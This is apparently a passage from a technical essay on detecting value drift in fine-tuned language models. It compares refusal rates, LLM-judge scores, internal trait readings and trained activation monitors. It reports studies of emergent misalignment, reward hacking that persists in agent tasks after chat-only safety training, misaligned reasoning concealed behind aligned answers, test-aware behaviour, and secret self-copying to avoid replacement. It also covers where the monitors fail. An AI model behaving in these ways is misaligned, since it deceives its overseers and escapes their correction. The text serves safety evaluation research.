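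Kaplan has published the labels and scores for individual replies, so anyone can check whether the judge gave high ratings to replies labeled as compliance, and whether those ratings rose after fine-tuning. Other researchers can ask him for the replies themselves to check whether the high ratings were justified.

### Steady refusals with worse answers to open questions

A refusal test covers only requests that a model might decline, so it can miss emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In the insecure-code experiment that Kaplan cites, training on the same code presented as educational caused little misalignment, so learning to write insecure code wasn't enough by itself to cause the effect.

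In another study that Kaplan cites, fine-tuning nine open models on insecure code raised the misalignment rate only from 0.07% to 0.68%. Even a perfect test of refusals wouldn't detect this change if the models gave misaligned answers only to ordinary questions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect in models that had never had safety training. Those models had not learned to refuse harmful requests, so their misalignment can't have come from losing that training. This is a reason to measure refusals and answers to open questions separately.

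Kaplan's results show that refusal rates and judged content can change independently. He fine-tuned Qwen on risky financial advice and compared it with a version trained on prudent advice. With reasoning on, the judge rated the risky-advice version 0.44 points lower on self-interest and 0.71 lower on oversight, but 0.06 points higher on harmful requests. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have seen no deterioration.

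The evidence for this split is modest. The share of aligned self-interest replies fell by 6.1 points, but when Kaplan left out replies that took no position, it fell by 4.5 points and the interval included zero. The pattern also did not appear in Llama, where the same training lowered the judge's rating by 3.19 points on self-interest and 4.74 on harmful requests.

The benign control for Qwen without reasoning shows the reverse. It refused far fewer harmful requests than the original model, but its aligned rate on self-interest did not fall. A developer who relied on refusals would conclude that the model's values had deteriorated in general, which the self-interest results do not support.

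*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and compares each fine-tuned model with a benign control. It tracks refusals, coherence and capability separately, because a model that refuses a question or writes nonsense gives no clear evidence about its values. Across 8 models and 13 training sets, models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed.

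Even a content judge can miss drift if it rates only one kind of task. Kaplan describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. Additional safety training on chat-style prompts made its chat answers look aligned, but it remained misaligned when acting as an agent.

### More refusals without better judgement

OpenAI's 2023 update of GPT-4 moved in the opposite direction from its later safe-completions. Chen and colleagues found that the June version directly answered fewer sensitive questions than the March version, and that the average reply to them shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. The March version often explained its refusals, while the June version tended to give a one-line apology. A judge scoring harm would probably rate both kinds of refusal as safe, but on OpenAI's later helpfulness scale,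 a refusal that explains the risks would score 2 and a bare apology 1.

The update also made GPT-4 less willing to answer harmless questions. Its response rate on the opinion-survey questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. When asked about the future influence of the United States, the March version gave a prediction, while the June version replied that it had no personal opinions. Some developers would want a model to decline such questions, so the drop isn't necessarily over-refusal.

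Weidener and colleagues measure whether a model refuses the right requests by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. The result, called Youden's J, is 1 if the model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

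A test with only plainly harmful requests would not have detected that change. Weidener and colleagues also gave each model 15 such requests, five times each, and Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 refused every time. But the dual-use prompts in the main test describe legitimate research, so people can disagree about whether a model should refuse them. A high J shows that a model distinguishes between levels of risk, but not that it starts refusing at the right level.

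### Redirection without refusal

A model can also avoid a harmful answer without saying that it is refusing, for example by turning to a safer topic or answering a milder version of the question. A search for refusal phrases would count this as compliance, while a content judge would probably rate it safe. If an update made such answers more common, refusals would seem to fall while judged safety held steady or rose.

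*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* covers this behaviour in one of four tests of deployed AI systems. The other three showed that behaviour could vary between hosts of DeepSeek V3, between languages within one service, and between repeated queries over 30 days. The paper also reviewed public documents from 13 providers, and none fully connected the model in a published safety evaluation with the system that users reach.

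This limits what an outside auditor can conclude from a change in redirection. The provider may have updated the model, but it may also have changed the hidden instructions, the moderation filter or the rules that decide which model answers. If the auditor can't hold those constant, they can attribute the change only to the service as a whole, and it isn't evidence of value drift in the model.

### Classifying replies before judging them

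To settle a conflict between refusals and judged harm, the evaluator needs both measurements for the same replies. The first step is to put each reply into one of four classes, without knowing which version wrote it:

- Flat refusal: the reply declines and offers nothing else.
- Redirection: the reply withholds the requested content but offers an alternative or a safer topic.
- Partial answer: the reply provides some of the requested content.
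- Full answer: the reply provides all of it.

The evaluator should count empty replies and filter messages separately. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tells labelers to read the entire reply and consider only whether it completes the task, so an opening apology doesn't decide the label. A disclaimer shouldn't decide it either. *From Behavior to Mechanism* has a category for replies that provide the requested content but disavow it, but here they still count as answers.

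In the second step, a judge rates the content of each reply, and the evaluator compares the ratings within each class. *RADE* recommends a similar combination, because counting changed outcomes can't detect a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same.

Suppose that the developer of the customer-service model does this for the 200 harmful requests. Both of the following invented results match the fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, if redirections count as refusals:

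| Class of reply | Old version | New version, first result | New version, second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 170, none harmful | 60, none harmful | 155, none harmful |
| Redirection | 10, none harmful | 100, of which 1 harmful | 5, none harmful |
| Partial answer | 8, of which 4 harmful | 32, of which 5 harmful | 6, of which 3 harmful |
| Full answer | 12, all harmful | 8, all harmful | 34, all harmful |
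| All replies judged harmful | 8% | 7% | 18.5% |

In the first result, redirections have replaced most of the flat refusals, and there are fewer full answers. Most of the new partial answers are safe. If the developer had counted only flat refusals, the refusal rate would have fallen from 85% to 30%, which looks alarming but gives little information about harm. In the second result, the new version fully answers 22 more harmful requests, so the lower refusal rate reflects a real deterioration.

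The first result doesn't show that the update made the model safer. With 200 replies from each version, treated as unpaired, the 95% interval for the change in judged harm runs from about −6 to +4 points. The developer would need more requests to rule out a small increase. They should also rate the severity of the five harmful partial answers and the harmful redirection after reading them, since one detailed answer about a weapon may matter more than several mild failures. Classifying replies to harmless requests in the same way would show whether the new version still refuses them.

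## When the judge is the source of the disagreement

A judge's score can conflict with a refusal rate because the two measure different things or because the judge is wrong. Evaluators often tolerate a judge's mistakes because the same judge scores both versions. Kaplan argues that a drift test checks whether a fixed measurement has changed, so the judge has to be consistent, but not perfect or more capable than the model it rates. In his account, a judge that is too lenient with the old version will be equally lenient with the new one, so the error cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. As evidence, he cites his null test, which showed almost no average difference even though some labels were wrong.

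The null test can't rule out the judge as the source of the disagreement. Both samples come from the same version, so the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both at the same rates. An update changes the replies, and the new ones may be easier or harder for the judge to rate correctly.

### What cancels and what doesn't

Let $p$ be the true share of harmful replies. The hit rate $h$ is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and the false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful. The judge then reports a harm rate of

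$$\hat p = hp + a(1-p) = a + (h-a)\,p$$

If $h$ and $a$ are the same for both versions, the reported change is

$$\hat p_2 - \hat p_1 = (h-a)(p_2-p_1)$$

The constant $a$ cancels, as expected from Kaplan's argument, but the measured change is only $h - a$ times the true change. If a judge flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, $h - a$ is zero, so the measured change is zero whatever the true change is.

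Kaplan tested his classifier on published answers to 200 medical questions. It labeled 77% of the harmful answers harmful and every correct answer safe, so $h = 0.77$ and $a = 0$ are realistic values. With these values, a true rise of 40 points would be measured as about 31. After training entirely on harmful advice, Qwen without reasoning gave medical answers that the classifier labeled harmful 54% of the time. If those answers were as easy to recognise as the published ones, the true rate would be about 70%.

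The same factor affects precision. A test that can detect a 5-point change in the judge's labels can detect a true change of 6.5 points, and equivalence bounds widen in the same proportion. Two judges can also disagree about the size of a change without either favouring one version. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, one would measure a true 20-point rise as 18 points and the other as 10.

### When the error rates change with the update

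If the new version's harmful replies are subtler, $h$ falls, so judged harm can drop while true harm rises. In the first invented result for the customer-service model in the previous section, judged harm on 200 requests fell from 8% to 7% as partial answers and redirections became more common. Suppose the judge had no false alarms but caught 80% of the old version's harmful replies, which were mostly full answers, and only 50% of the new version's. True harm would then have risen from 10% to 14%.

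Checking only the flagged replies wouldn't reveal this error, because all 14 replies that the judge flagged in the new version are harmful. The 14 harmful replies it missed are among the 186 it rated safe.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on which model it rates. Two judges labeled answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect. The answers came from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The factor $h - a$ is Youden's J, the statistic that Weidener and colleagues applied to refusals, and it has the same value whichever label counts as a hit:

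| Subject | Judge | $h - a$ on Gemma's answers | $h - a$ on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences are much larger than noise in biology but not in mathematics. Even so, the two models' true accuracy in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, and Mistral Large's labels showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction. These models come from different companies, and a routine update would probably change a judge's accuracy less.

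Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, compared replies from the same models under different prompts. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and follow-up prompts then pressed them to varying degrees. An automatic scorer, which sent ambiguous replies to a judge, flagged replies that made unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, it had an F1 score of 0.916, a measure that combines the share of true cases found with the share of flags that are correct. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, although most readers would take an F1 score of 0.916 as a sign of a reliable scorer. The groups were small, and a test across all six prompts did not rule out equal rates.

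Crayton's matched comparison is stronger evidence. For 300 combinations of model and question, the automatic scorer reported 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model than after a neutral one. With labels from a separate reference model, the difference was 2.3 points. The automatic scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. On another pair of prompts, the two estimates differed by 0.3 points, so errors do sometimes cancel. Because the reference labels also came from a language model, the study shows that scorers can disagree about a change but not which of them is right.

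### Correcting the judge's rates

An evaluator who knows $h$ and $a$ can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\hat p - a}{h - a}$$

The two error rates come from human labels on a sample of replies. Labeling is expensive, but Fiedler warns against estimating the rates once and using them for both versions, because the division magnifies any mismatch. In the customer-service example, applying the old version's hit rate of 0.8 to both would give harm rates of 10% for the old version and 8.75% for the new one. The apparent improvement would grow from 1 point to 1.25, although harm actually rose by 4 points. In Fiedler's simulations, this kind of correction could give a worse answer than the judge's raw labels.

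Separate estimates avoid the mismatch but may be imprecise. If 10% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 harmful ones, so the standard error of $h$ is about 9 points. In another comparison, Crayton's correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's overall rate without using either error rate. People label a random sample of each version's replies. The evaluator subtracts the judge's labels from theirs and adds the average difference to the judge's overall rate for that version. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined form of this method performed better than the formula when the judge was poor or its accuracy differed between models.

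Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the related question of whether one version's harm rate is below a tolerance $t$. The judge's equivalent of that tolerance is $t' = a + (h-a)\,t$. They lower it further to allow for chance error in the judged sample and in the estimates of $h$ and $a$:

$$c = t' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{t'(1-t')}{n_J} + t^2\,\frac{h(1-h)}{n_1} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_0}}$$

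Here $n_J$ is the number of judged replies, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless replies that people have labeled. Suppose a developer tolerates a harm rate of 10% and uses a judge with $h = 0.77$ and $a = 0$, each estimated from 200 labeled replies. A 10% harm rate corresponds to a judged rate of 7.7%, and with 2,000 judged replies the cutoff is 6.6%. A judged rate of 7% would therefore fail, even though it is below 10%.

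Feng and colleagues also work out when a judge is worth using. It improves on the human labels alone only if

$$(h-a)^2 > \frac{t^2\,\frac{h(1-h)}{p} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{1-p}}{p(1-p)}$$

In the same example with a true harm rate of 8%, the judge passes this test if it raises no false alarms but fails if its false-alarm rate is 5%. Most replies are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong labels, and uncertainty about that rate outweighs the benefit of a large judged sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar comparison for estimates of accuracy and finds that judges help in more situations as either error rate falls.

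The method has limits for work on values. It treats each reply as a pass or a fail and assumes the human labels are right, although people often disagree about safety. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare.

### Ceilings and blind spots

A judge can miss a change when scores are already at one end of its scale. With reasoning on, 97% of the replies from Kaplan's benign control for Qwen scored 7 out of 7. The judge can't record an improvement in those replies, and a reply that gets slightly worse may still earn a 7. Near the ceiling, the seven-point scale gives little more information than a yes-or-no label. Kaplan recommends questions on which the model doesn't start near the top or bottom of the scale.

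A judge's blind spots are harder to fix. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, mostly on whether users' requests were safe. One set contained 194 prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, near the end of the judges' training data. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Without that explanation, a judge could miss drift that shows up in new slang.

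The judges were much less flexible about the definition of safety. They seldom changed their verdicts when the instructions departed from their usual standards, for example by declaring a normally acceptable topic unsafe. A developer with unusual rules may therefore get ratings based on the judge's own standards. If an update changes only how well a model follows the developer's rules, both $h$ and $a$ may be close to zero for the affected replies, and more data won't help. Kaplan acknowledges this limit and a separate problem that no judge can solve, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

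### How much depends on the choice of judge

*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, ICML 2026) proposes a procedure for reviewing safety updates. The procedure gives both versions of a model the same fixed set of safety tests, has a specified judge label the replies, and applies an exact statistical test to the paired results. Across 10 model pairs and 12 single-judge policies, the test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations.

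Replacing the statistical test with an alternative left the outcome unchanged in 95 of 96 comparisons. The choice of judge mattered far more. For one pair, none of the 12 judges would have blocked the update, while for another, 11 would have. Some of that range reflects real differences between updates, but not all of it can. If every rejection was a block, the judges split on at least six of the 10 pairs, because there were 56 blocks in total and no more than 11 on any pair. A developer who used only one judge on one of those pairs would not have known that another judge would have reversed the decision.

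Five people also labeled 300 cases without knowing the judges' verdicts. They agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their labels showed that some judges were "stable-but-uninformative". In the formula, such a judge probably has a hit rate close to its false-alarm rate. In the extreme case, a judge that calls every reply safe would pass any null test because its labels never change, but it would never detect drift.

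### When the judge itself is updated

The cancellation argument depends on the judge staying the same, but providers update judges too. If the old judge scored the old version of the model and a new judge scores the new version, the difference in scores reflects changes in both the model and the judge.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the second change separately. He registered the analysis in advance and had 12 judges score the same 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All five version changes moved the average score by more than chance could explain:

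| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts differed in direction even within the Sonnet line. Sunkavalli had also predicted that the judges' agreement with human graders would stay the same, which would have made the shifts hard to notice, but agreement changed in four of the five cases. The study covers essays rather than values, and it can't separate the effects of a new model from those of changes in the service that hosts it.

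A new judge prompt can have an even larger effect. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, from ICLR 2026, reports average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 for the same eight saved outputs under three judge versions, which appear to differ in their instructions. The first version marked all eight outputs as breaking the required format, while the other two marked none. Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that a small edit to a rubric can change the average score from 0 to 10.

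In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked models to review conference submissions and counted the share that each model rated on the "accept" side. The share fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn papers, and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not narrow the gap between the two Opus versions, which was 79 points with that instruction.

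Guo tested whether the newer versions wrote harsher critiques or scored more strictly by removing the scores from the written critiques and having each version rate the other's. Replacing an earlier critique with a later one lowered the accept share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The later Opus critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, up from 12 in the earlier ones. Much of the change therefore came from harsher critiques.

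A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. On Guo's main sample, Opus 4.6 placed 82% of papers on the accept side and Opus 5.5 placed 12%, compared with 31% of human reviews. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax as judges. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size brought a robust improvement. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found no consistent gain from newer versions when judges rated documents' relevance to a search.

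An evaluator can test a replacement judge on anchors, a fixed set of saved replies that the old judge has already scored. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives a rule for what to do next:

- If only the average level has moved, the evaluator can adjust the new scores to match the old scale.
- If the replies have changed order, the evaluator has to rescore all of them.
- If the new judge can no longer tell good replies from bad ones, the evaluator shouldn't use it.

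Guo's Opus versions would fall under the second case. Their rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version.

In Sunkavalli's results, rescoring 20 anchor essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average, but the judges still disagreed with people about individual essays.

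### A procedure for judged comparisons

These results suggest five steps for an evaluator who relies on a judge:

1. Fix the judge's version, prompt and settings, and record them with the scores.
2. Save every reply from both versions.
3. Rescore both sets of replies whenever any part of the judge changes.
4. Add a second judge from another model family.
5. Have people label the replies on which the judges disagree, along with a random sample of the rest.

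It is hard to keep a hosted judge at one version. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found that providers' public documents don't consistently give an identifier for the version that answers a request. Providers can also withdraw a judge, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study. An open model on the evaluator's own hardware avoids both problems. With a hosted judge, the evaluator can rescore the anchors at every evaluation to check for unannounced changes.

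A developer who has saved the old version's replies can separate a change in the judge from a change in the model. Suppose the developer of the customer-service model had replaced the judge between the two ratings. The old judge gave the old version 6.1, and the new judge gave the new version 6.3. If the new judge rates the old replies at 6.5, switching judges added 0.4 points and the model's rating fell by 0.2. Without the old replies, the developer would have recorded a 0.2-point improvement.

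A second judge is more useful than repeated ratings from the first. Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples add little when a judge's errors are correlated, and Sunkavalli found that averaging them makes a score steadier but not more accurate. Kaplan had a judge from another model family rate 600 of his replies, and its ratings agreed closely with the first judge's. Such agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because judges from different families can share a blind spot. Most of the judges in the study by Alloula and colleagues did.

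Contested replies are the best place to look for a judge's mistakes, but they can't show how often it makes them. Crayton's automatic scorer had an F1 score of only 0.669 on a sample with a larger share of difficult cases, compared with 0.916 on the balanced sample. The judge's error rate should therefore come from a random sample. That sample should include replies to the same prompts from both versions, labeled by people who don't know which version wrote which. It also has to be large, since by Crayton's estimate, detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 harmless replies from each side of the comparison. The developer of the customer-service model had only 200 replies per version, which was enough to find individual mistakes by the judge but not to show that its errors cancel out between the versions.

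## Testing the metrics on updates whose effect is known

When two metrics disagree about an ordinary update, the evaluator can't check either one because nobody knows what the update did. One solution is to make extra updates just to test the metrics. The evaluator trains known amounts of harmful behaviour into the model and records how much each metric changes. A good metric should detect the harmful updates, change more as the amount of harmful behaviour rises, and change little after a harmless update of the same size.

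### Building the test updates

Kaplan followed this plan in his fine-tunes on 6,000 medical questions. The benign control had only correct answers (a 0% dose), and for each higher dose he replaced a larger share of them with harmful answers to the same questions. Any difference between the resulting models therefore comes from the harmful answers or from chance in training. To estimate the effect of chance, he repeated three of the fine-tunes with a different random seed, and the behavioural results agreed within their intervals.

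Testing a metric on several updates, each trained on a different amount of harmful data, shows not only whether the metric responds, as a single harmful update would, but also how much harmful data is needed to trigger a response and whether the response is gradual or sudden.

The evaluator controls the content of the training data but not its effect. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models on number sequences that other researchers had designed to cause misalignment, but the models did not become misaligned. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in Qwen's prompt, without any fine-tuning, and found no drift on self-interest. An evaluator therefore has to check that the harmful training worked before concluding that a metric failed to detect its effect. Kaplan checked this by asking each version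 medical questions that he had left out of its training.

The control also has to isolate the suspected cause. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models became highly compliant with harmful requests after repeated training in which each model was its own teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the initial teacher's answers did not have this effect, which suggests that the recursive training caused it. The misaligned models did as well as before on unrelated tasks, so a test of general capability would have missed the change.

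### The same update with reasoning on and off

These are Kaplan's results for Qwen. Drift is the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the benign control. The last column shows how far the internal reading for power-seeking moved, as a share of its shift at 100% harmful. A dash means he gives no figure.

| Harmful share of training answers | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Power-seeking reading |
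|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.5 | – | – |
| 5% | −0.6 | – | – |
| 7.5% | 0.0 | – | −1% |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 95% | −9.6 | – | – |
| 99% | −13.6 | – | – |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seems to resist the harmful training until harmful data makes up about 90% of the training set. At 75%, the internal reading had already made most of its shift, but the drift of −1.2 points was not significant and the judge's rating fell by only 0.02 on the seven-point scale.

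The classifier and the judge both scored replies that the model had written after reasoning. Their agreement is evidence that they scored those replies correctly, but it can't show whether the model would reply the same way in another setting, so it isn't enough to reject the internal reading.

Kaplan then switched reasoning off and kept the same weights, questions and scorers. At 75% harmful, the aligned rate was 30.4 points below the control's, and the judge's rating was 1.74 points lower. The model's medical answers were harmful 42% of the time, compared with 2% with reasoning on. The reasoning setting therefore explains why the same weights had looked unchanged.

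The original comparison was also less direct than it seemed, because the internal readings and the first set of answers differed in both the kind of metric and the reasoning setting. Kaplan took the readings from the prompt, with reasoning switched off. Once the settings matched, the conflict largely disappeared. A reading taken after the model had reasoned might have agreed with the reasoned answers, but Kaplan didn't take one.

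Internal readings match behaviour less closely in Llama, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan describes both readings and behaviour as near their full shift at 75% harmful. But his figures put the power-seeking reading at 94% of its full shift, self-interest drift at only 61%, and harmful medical advice at about half. An internal reading can show that a model has moved in a harmful direction without showing how much its behaviour has changed.

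### What the reasoning phase contributes

Kaplan limited the length of the model's reasoning to find out how much reasoning keeps the drift out of the answers. When the reasoning reached the limit, the software ended it and the model wrote its answer.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, 75% harmful | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Self-interest drift, 100% harmful | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |
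| Aligned rate of the benign control | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |

At 75% harmful, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift, even though the software cut the reasoning short in most cases. A limit of zero gives the same prompt as switching reasoning off, yet the drift was −20.9 points instead of −30.4, and −22.9 in a later run. All three results show a large change, but its exact size is uncertain.

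In the main series, if the model used up all its tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. With a 4,096-token limit and no retries, a drift of about 4 points was detectable at 75% harmful. The retries may therefore have removed some of the drift, because it seems to be larger in the longest deliberations.

Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one sentence repeated. At 75% harmful, the drift was about 15 points with either filler, compared with 23 with no reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. This suggests that part of the effect comes from merely having a reasoning phase. The evidence is weak, because the difference between filler and no reasoning was significant in only one of four comparisons, and Kaplan added these comparisons after seeing the data.

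A ceiling effect explains only part of the gap between the results with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the control was aligned 96.6% of the time, which left little room for differences between versions. With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful answers cut the odds of an aligned reply from about 7.2 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. If it had cut the odds by the same factor with reasoning on, the aligned rate would have fallen about 12 points, to about 84%, but the measured drop was 1.2 points.

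Kaplan offers two explanations for the rest. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training regain influence over its answers. Fine-tuning on answers that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but he hasn't done that.

Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning toward a harmful position and then hiding it. At 75% harmful, the classifier found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. He reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in 40% to 80% of a misaligned model's misaligned responses. His check is rough because he had validated the classifier on answers, not on reasoning.

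### Metrics that respond to harmless updates

Internal readings can also make a harmless update look harmful. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice did not make it less aligned on self-interest, but it shifted the power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift caused by harmful answers. An evaluator who compared the new version only with the original could have mistaken this large shift for a sign of harm.

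Comparing the two effects side by side shows what each metric responds to. These are Kaplan's results for Qwen:

| Metric | Correct advice, compared with the original | 100% harmful advice, compared with correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned rate on self-interest, reasoning on | +1.1 points, not significant | −12.1 points |
| Aligned rate on self-interest, reasoning off | +5.0 points, marginal | −42.9 points |
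| Power-seeking reading | About twice the shift in the next column | A clear shift |
| Questions on which the model ran out of tokens at least once | From almost none to 30% | From 30% to 40% |

The count of unfinished replies needs no judge and clearly shows that fine-tuning changed the model, but it is almost useless for distinguishing harmful training from harmless training. The power-seeking reading changes after both kinds of training, so only its difference from the benign control can be used to assess harm.

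Internal readings also vary from one training run to the next. Two fine-tunes on the same data with different seeds differed by 16% of the full shift on power-seeking and by 22% on confidence. Different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. An uncertainty interval based on the prompts alone would therefore be far too narrow, so the evaluator also needs repeated training runs.

In the customer-service model, the divergence on value questions rose from a reference of 0.01 bits to 0.09 bits. The developer could run a benign control by fine-tuning the old version on the same number of carefully checked customer-service replies. If the control produced a divergence of 0.08 bits, most of the original divergence would be what any fine-tuning of that size causes. If it produced 0.02 bits, the developer would have good reason to look for something unusual in the original training data.

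### Single readings and trained monitors

Nghiem and colleagues designed the internal readings that Kaplan used. For each of seven traits, they wrote five system prompts that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, and combined each with 30 questions. They recorded the model's activations just before it would reply. With $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ as the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, the trait's direction $d_t$ and the model's movement along it are

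$$d_t = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\|\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\|}, \qquad \Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}) \cdot d_t$$

The old and new averages come from prompts that don't mention the seven traits, which are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

A single axis through the seven traits explained 78.6% of the variation across 48 fine-tunes. But distance along that axis was not enough to identify harm. Two versions of Llama had moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict a model's rate of misaligned answers from its readings on all seven traits. They tested it on 468 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers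 were misaligned.

They compared it with several alternatives, including persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. This method also finds the direction of a trait in a model's activations, but Nghiem and colleagues' adaptation used activations from generated replies and only one trait, "evil".

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
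|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, linear formula | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One persona vector, linear formula | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance along the main axis, random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total change in activations, random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

A random forest combines many decision trees, so it can learn patterns that a linear formula can't. With linear formulas, the seven traits had no clear advantage over one persona vector. The best result came from using the seven traits with a random forest. The choice of traits also mattered. A random forest using seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

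Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched control. They fine-tuned four models on extreme-sports stories that endorsed recklessness, and separately on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. In Llama and Qwen, the safe stories moved the readings 72% and 65% as far as the reckless ones did. Even so, the random forest flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints across the experiment and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. This is consistent with Kaplan, who compared the traits one at a time, because the pattern across traits can separate harmful from harmless training even when a single trait can't.

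The monitor gave little advance warning. Across 24 harmful training runs, it raised the alarm before the answers crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that, once trained on examples, it needs no generated replies or judge.

The monitor also needs training examples from models and updates like the ones it will monitor. The main experiments used a method that trains a small set of added parameters. When the researchers retrained all the parameters instead, the monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed all the dangerous checkpoints without new training examples and 16.4% with them. It also never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned at the start.

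Reasoning models pose a further problem, because the monitor learns which readings are dangerous from the answers paired with them. The four models in the main experiments answer without reasoning first. A monitor trained on Kaplan's Qwen with reasoning on would probably learn to classify the 75% version's readings as safe.

### Chat answers and agent tasks

A model can also do well on a test because the test resembles its safety training. In the coding experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Kaplan describes, extra safety training made the model's chat answers look aligned, but the model remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, taking actions with software. An evaluator who relied on the chat tests would have concluded that the misalignment was gone.

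*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) explains why the two kinds of test may give different results. A questionnaire might tell a model that the company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to notice the replacement among emails, files and unrelated messages, and nobody would list copying itself as an option. It would also act over many steps and see the results of its actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether chat answers predict what agents do.

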